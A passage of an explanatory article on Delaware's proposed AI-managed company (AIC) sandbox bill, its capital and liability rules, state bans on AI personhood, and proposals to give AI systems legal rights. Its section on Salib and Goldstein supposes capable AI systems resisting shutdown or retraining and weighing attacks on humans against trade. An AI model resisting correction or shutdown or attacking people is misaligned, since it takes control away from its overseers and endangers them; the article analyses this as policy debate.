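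### What Delaware's AI company could do

John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that AI agents will do business whether or not a law provides for it, that a ban would push them offshore, and that a registered company with some capital gives injured parties something to sue.

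The bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a 36-page draft dated 2 June. An AIC could own property, make contracts, take on debts, sue and be sued in its own name, and pursue any lawful business except banking. An ordinary LLC can already do all this, but the bill would also make the AI agent the company's manager and legal agent, which a program cannot currently be in the United States.

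If the umbrella shop became an AIC, the AI agent would still own nothing. The umbrellas would belong to the company and the profits to its single owner, called the member in the bill. The legal identity would also be the company's, although *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as giving AI agents a legal identity of their own.

The bill also answers a question that troubled the judges in *Quoine v. B2C2*, who had to ask what a trading program's author had known. Courts would presume that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent has stored or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. Because a model trained on much of the internet can derive a great deal, the two agents that were ready to buy January's onions for Anthropic's office shop would probably have counted as knowing about the 1958 ban on onion futures.

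The draft bill gives the AI agent less control over lawsuits than its supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. But under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name.

The other restriction could exclude most shops. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the bill defines as an entity, and the bill's definition of an entity leaves out individuals. Read literally, the bill would let the umbrella shop supply hotels but not sell an umbrella to a passer-by, and it would rule out a shop like Andon Market. This may be a drafting slip, since Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez stress that consumer-protection law would apply in full.

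### Who would stand behind the company

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state lets selected firms try something new under supervision and may waive some of its rules. Only an organisation formed in Delaware could apply, and it would become the AIC's sole member. It would have to sign the founding certificate under penalty of perjury, name an individual for officials to contact, and confirm that it can switch the AI agent off. It could choose to insure itself through the AIC.

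On 1 November, Cawley (2026) reported in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* on a state proposal that needs "only a single human". This is almost certainly the same plan, because Delaware's bill has a single-member rule and was in the news that week. But the headline is inaccurate. In the sandbox, the single member is an organisation, which has people of its own, and the AIC also needs a registered agent with a human who is generally present at its office. The AI could not set up the business either, because the member has to form it.

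The member's heaviest duty is to keep the company "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC must always hold a minimum amount, set by the Secretary of State, in cash or something close to it. Suppose the minimum is $10,000 and the umbrella shop starts with $15,000 in cash. If the AI agent spends $9,000 on stock, the shop has lost nothing, but it has only $6,000 in cash left. The member must then add $4,000, and a creditor can enforce that duty.

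In a real-money test, this would legally require the organiser to top up the agent's account or close the company. She could not let the agent run out of money to see what happened, a possibility threatened in the prompt for Anthropic's first office shop. Any honest profit figure would have to leave out the top-ups. The $1,000 annual tax alone would have used up the whole budget of a business in MMM-Bench.

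The member could make decisions too. It could change the AI agent's abilities and training, or dissolve the company whenever it liked. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself until then.

A committee of ten voting members would admit applicants and supervise them. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would have seats. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme would last 30 months. Officials could halt a test early if, for example, the company broke the law or strayed from its stated purpose. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary and how to complain.

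The AI agent and the member would each have to document every action they take in a signed record. Together, these records would come close to the log of human and AI decisions that a commenter on Hacker News wanted from Luna, and they would help outsiders judge a test if outsiders could see them. But the bill exempts whatever reaches the regulators from public-records requests. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies this as a question of transparency and accountability. The committee would have to publish a final report, but not the records.

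### The dispute over liability

According to Zeberkiewicz, a company would join the sandbox to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, argues that AI agents already make transactions and that it is unclear who is liable when they fail. That overstates the gap, since a tribunal readily held Air Canada liable when its chatbot misinformed a passenger.

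The bill would mainly change when a creditor of the AIC can pursue its member. If the AIC is adequately capitalised, a creditor cannot pursue the member merely because the AIC was the member's instrument or acted as its agent. The member loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Willful" includes a violation by someone who "should have known" that the law prohibits such conduct.

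If the organiser learned from the logs that the umbrella shop's agent was sending unlawful emails and didn't stop it, her company would probably lose the shield. If nobody had opened the logs, a court would have to decide whether the company had "used" the AIC to break the law, and the bill gives little guidance on that.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and poorly justified. Jenkins (2026), writing for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He also cites Ann Lipton, who writes on business law and questions whether the entity would protect its owners at all. How much an injured party could recover depends largely on the minimum capital, which the draft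 doesn't specify. A company with $10,000 could compensate a customer for a bad batch of umbrellas, but not a warehouse owner for a fire.

### How far the plan has got

Delaware has no AICs yet. The governor signed a joint resolution on 23 July 2025 directing the state's AI commission to design the sandbox, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). Delaware News reported that draft legislation was due by January 2026. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) said a subcommittee was still working on a draft. The draft appeared in June.

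Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, expects legislators to take it up in 2027. The bill needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, covering safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. The request about industry involvement has some basis, since Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry. Stan points out that the firm's founder wrote the July article with the official who would run the programme. The state also has a financial interest in the plan. Company taxes and fees bring in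 about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of company would add to them.

### Idaho, Utah and Ohio

Other states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. Since 2022 Idaho's code has barred personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and for a list of other things that includes land, plants, bodies of water and the weather. Both lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of nature as about software.

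These statutes would change little for a real-money test, because neither stops a company from letting an AI agent choose its stock. They might not apply to a Delaware AIC that traded in Boise or Salt Lake City, because the legal person would be the company. A court could disagree if somebody argued that the AIC amounted to AI personhood under another name.

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further. As introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in September 2025, it would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from owning property or financial accounts. It would also bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers of companies, which conflicts with Delaware's idea. The bill went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee, and it lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by 31 December 2026, when the two-year session ends.

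The ban on AI managers would change who holds the title of manager more than how companies are run. Aineko LLC, the Ohio company that ClawBank's agent Manfred reportedly formed, could name a human manager who approves whatever Manfred proposes. The company would then comply on paper, but outsiders would find it harder to learn who was running it.

The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a Delaware act, in force since 23 April 2026, that bars nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses or physicians. A state can let software manage a company and still reserve some legal positions for humans.

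### Electronic persons and the missing human

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Parliament left open whether that status should also cover robots that deal independently with third parties, which is the part that would matter to a shop.

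More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter. They thought the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and they argued against the legal models it might follow. Treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights. Treating it like a company would not work, they argued, because a company has humans who represent and direct it. A trust would need a human trustee. The European Parliament dropped the idea, and its 2020 recommendations on AI liability started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

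History supports the point about companies. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) traces legal personhood from Roman towns to modern corporations and New Zealand's Whanganui River, and finds that lawmakers granted it because it was useful, not because the recipient had a mind. This removes the common objection that AI can't be a legal person because it has no mind. But human guardians speak for the river, and directors and officers act for a corporation. Baeyaert would accept limited recognition of AI in particular fields as long as humans remain ultimately liable.

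Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a legislature can grant separately, so it could in principle give some to a machine. They object on practical grounds, because people could use a machine with legal personality to escape liability, and anyone it injured might win in court but collect nothing. They compare it with the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality, which ran out of money in 1985. English courts refused to make the member governments pay its debts.

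Delaware's capital rule partly addresses this, since the member has to put money in and creditors can demand it. But the Tin Council had plenty of money until its trading went wrong. A minimum that is enough for the umbrella shop's ordinary business may be far too low if its AI agent does something highly unusual.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that some future AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They want to prevent conflict between humans and capable AI systems that have their own goals. Humans can switch off or retrain such a system, which gives it a reason to resist, and people who foresee this have a reason to act first. Each side may then do better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

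Contracts could change that calculation, they argue, because a side that attacked would lose the gains from future trade. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 a year to the AI system and a successful attack would gain it 50 once. The system does better by trading if it expects the arrangement to last more than five years. A general promise not to switch the system off would be hard to believe, but many small, court-enforced contracts could build trust.

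The argument depends on the AI system wanting something it can buy, and on courts enforcing its rights against humans. Granting those rights could also backfire if trade made a hostile system rich enough to attack successfully. The argument is a weak reason to let Luna own the candles in Andon Market. Luna pursues a profit because it was prompted to, and it isn't obvious what it would do with the money.

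### Which duties would move

The table shows how each proposal would affect the work that human proxies do now. The 2017 resolution was a request for study, so it doesn't specify what would happen to most of these duties.

| Duty | Delaware's AIC | Electronic person (2017) | Salib and Goldstein's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the business | Member signs | Open | AI agent might not need a company |
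| Make contracts | AI agent, on the company's behalf | Possibly the robot | AI agent |
| Own the stock and profits | Company owns the stock; member is entitled to the profits | Open | AI agent |
| Pay debts and damages | Company; member tops up its capital | Robot pays damages | AI agent, while its money lasts |
| Start a lawsuit | Member | Open | AI agent |
| Pass the bank's identity check | Human behind the company | Open | Human, unless the rules change |
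| Sign tax forms | Human | Open | Human, unless the rules change |
| Do physical work | Hired workers | Hired workers or the robot | Hired workers |
| Halt the business | Member or officials | Open | Open; the AI agent might sue |

Delaware's plan would change little, since an AI agent can already make contracts for an ordinary LLC. The AIC would formally recognise the agent's position and give the member stronger protection from liability. But somebody would have to write an application with plans for testing and winding down the business, prove that there was enough capital, report to the state and keep records for two years afterwards. An organiser who wanted as little human help as possible would do better with the LLC.

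Patibanda-Sanchez has said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, according to Government Technology. Her bill keeps them and adds more. It also rules out the memberless company that Shawn Bayern described, because an AIC dissolves if it has no member and cannot have another AIC as its member.

The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would transfer far more to the AI agent. It could own the umbrella shop and keep its profits, and the organiser would become a lender or an investor. This would make a test easier to interpret in one way, because any extra money from her would be a loan or an investment with terms, and the shop's accounts would have to show it, though her advice would still be just as easy to leave out.

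### What a bank could still refuse

Under any of these proposals, a bank could still refuse the account, card or loan. Delaware can waive only its own rules, and the bank's identity checks come from federal law. An AIC would be created by a filing with the state, as an LLC is, so a bank would treat it as a company and ask which humans own or control it. The bill counts bank balances towards an AIC's minimum capital, so its drafters evidently expect AICs to have accounts.

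The question about control would be harder to answer for an AIC than for an LLC. The bank wants an individual with significant responsibility for managing the company, while the AIC's founding certificate would have to state that an AI agent manages it. The best candidate is probably an officer of the member, who can replace the agent or close the business. A cautious bank might find that unconvincing and decline, and a lender might insist on a personal guarantee, which would make a person liable for debts that the AIC was supposed to keep away from its owner.

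According to Spotlight Delaware, the investor Mark Cuban suggested in April 2026 that a state should let anyone form a company from an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Delaware's governor replied "On it!" Such a company could pay other programs without a bank. But under the draft, only money, currency, bank balances and certain short-term securities count towards the minimum capital, and it is unclear whether a stablecoin is any of these.

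Legal personhood alone would not remove the need for people, because banks ask for a human even when the customer is a company, which is already a legal person. They want to connect the money to somebody the police can find, a court can punish and a government can put on a sanctions list.

Congress could write an identity check for software, but it would first have to decide what the bank should identify. A human customer has one body and one date of birth, whereas an operator can run fifty copies of an AI agent at once, or replace the agent's model and keep its name, as Andon Labs did with Luna.
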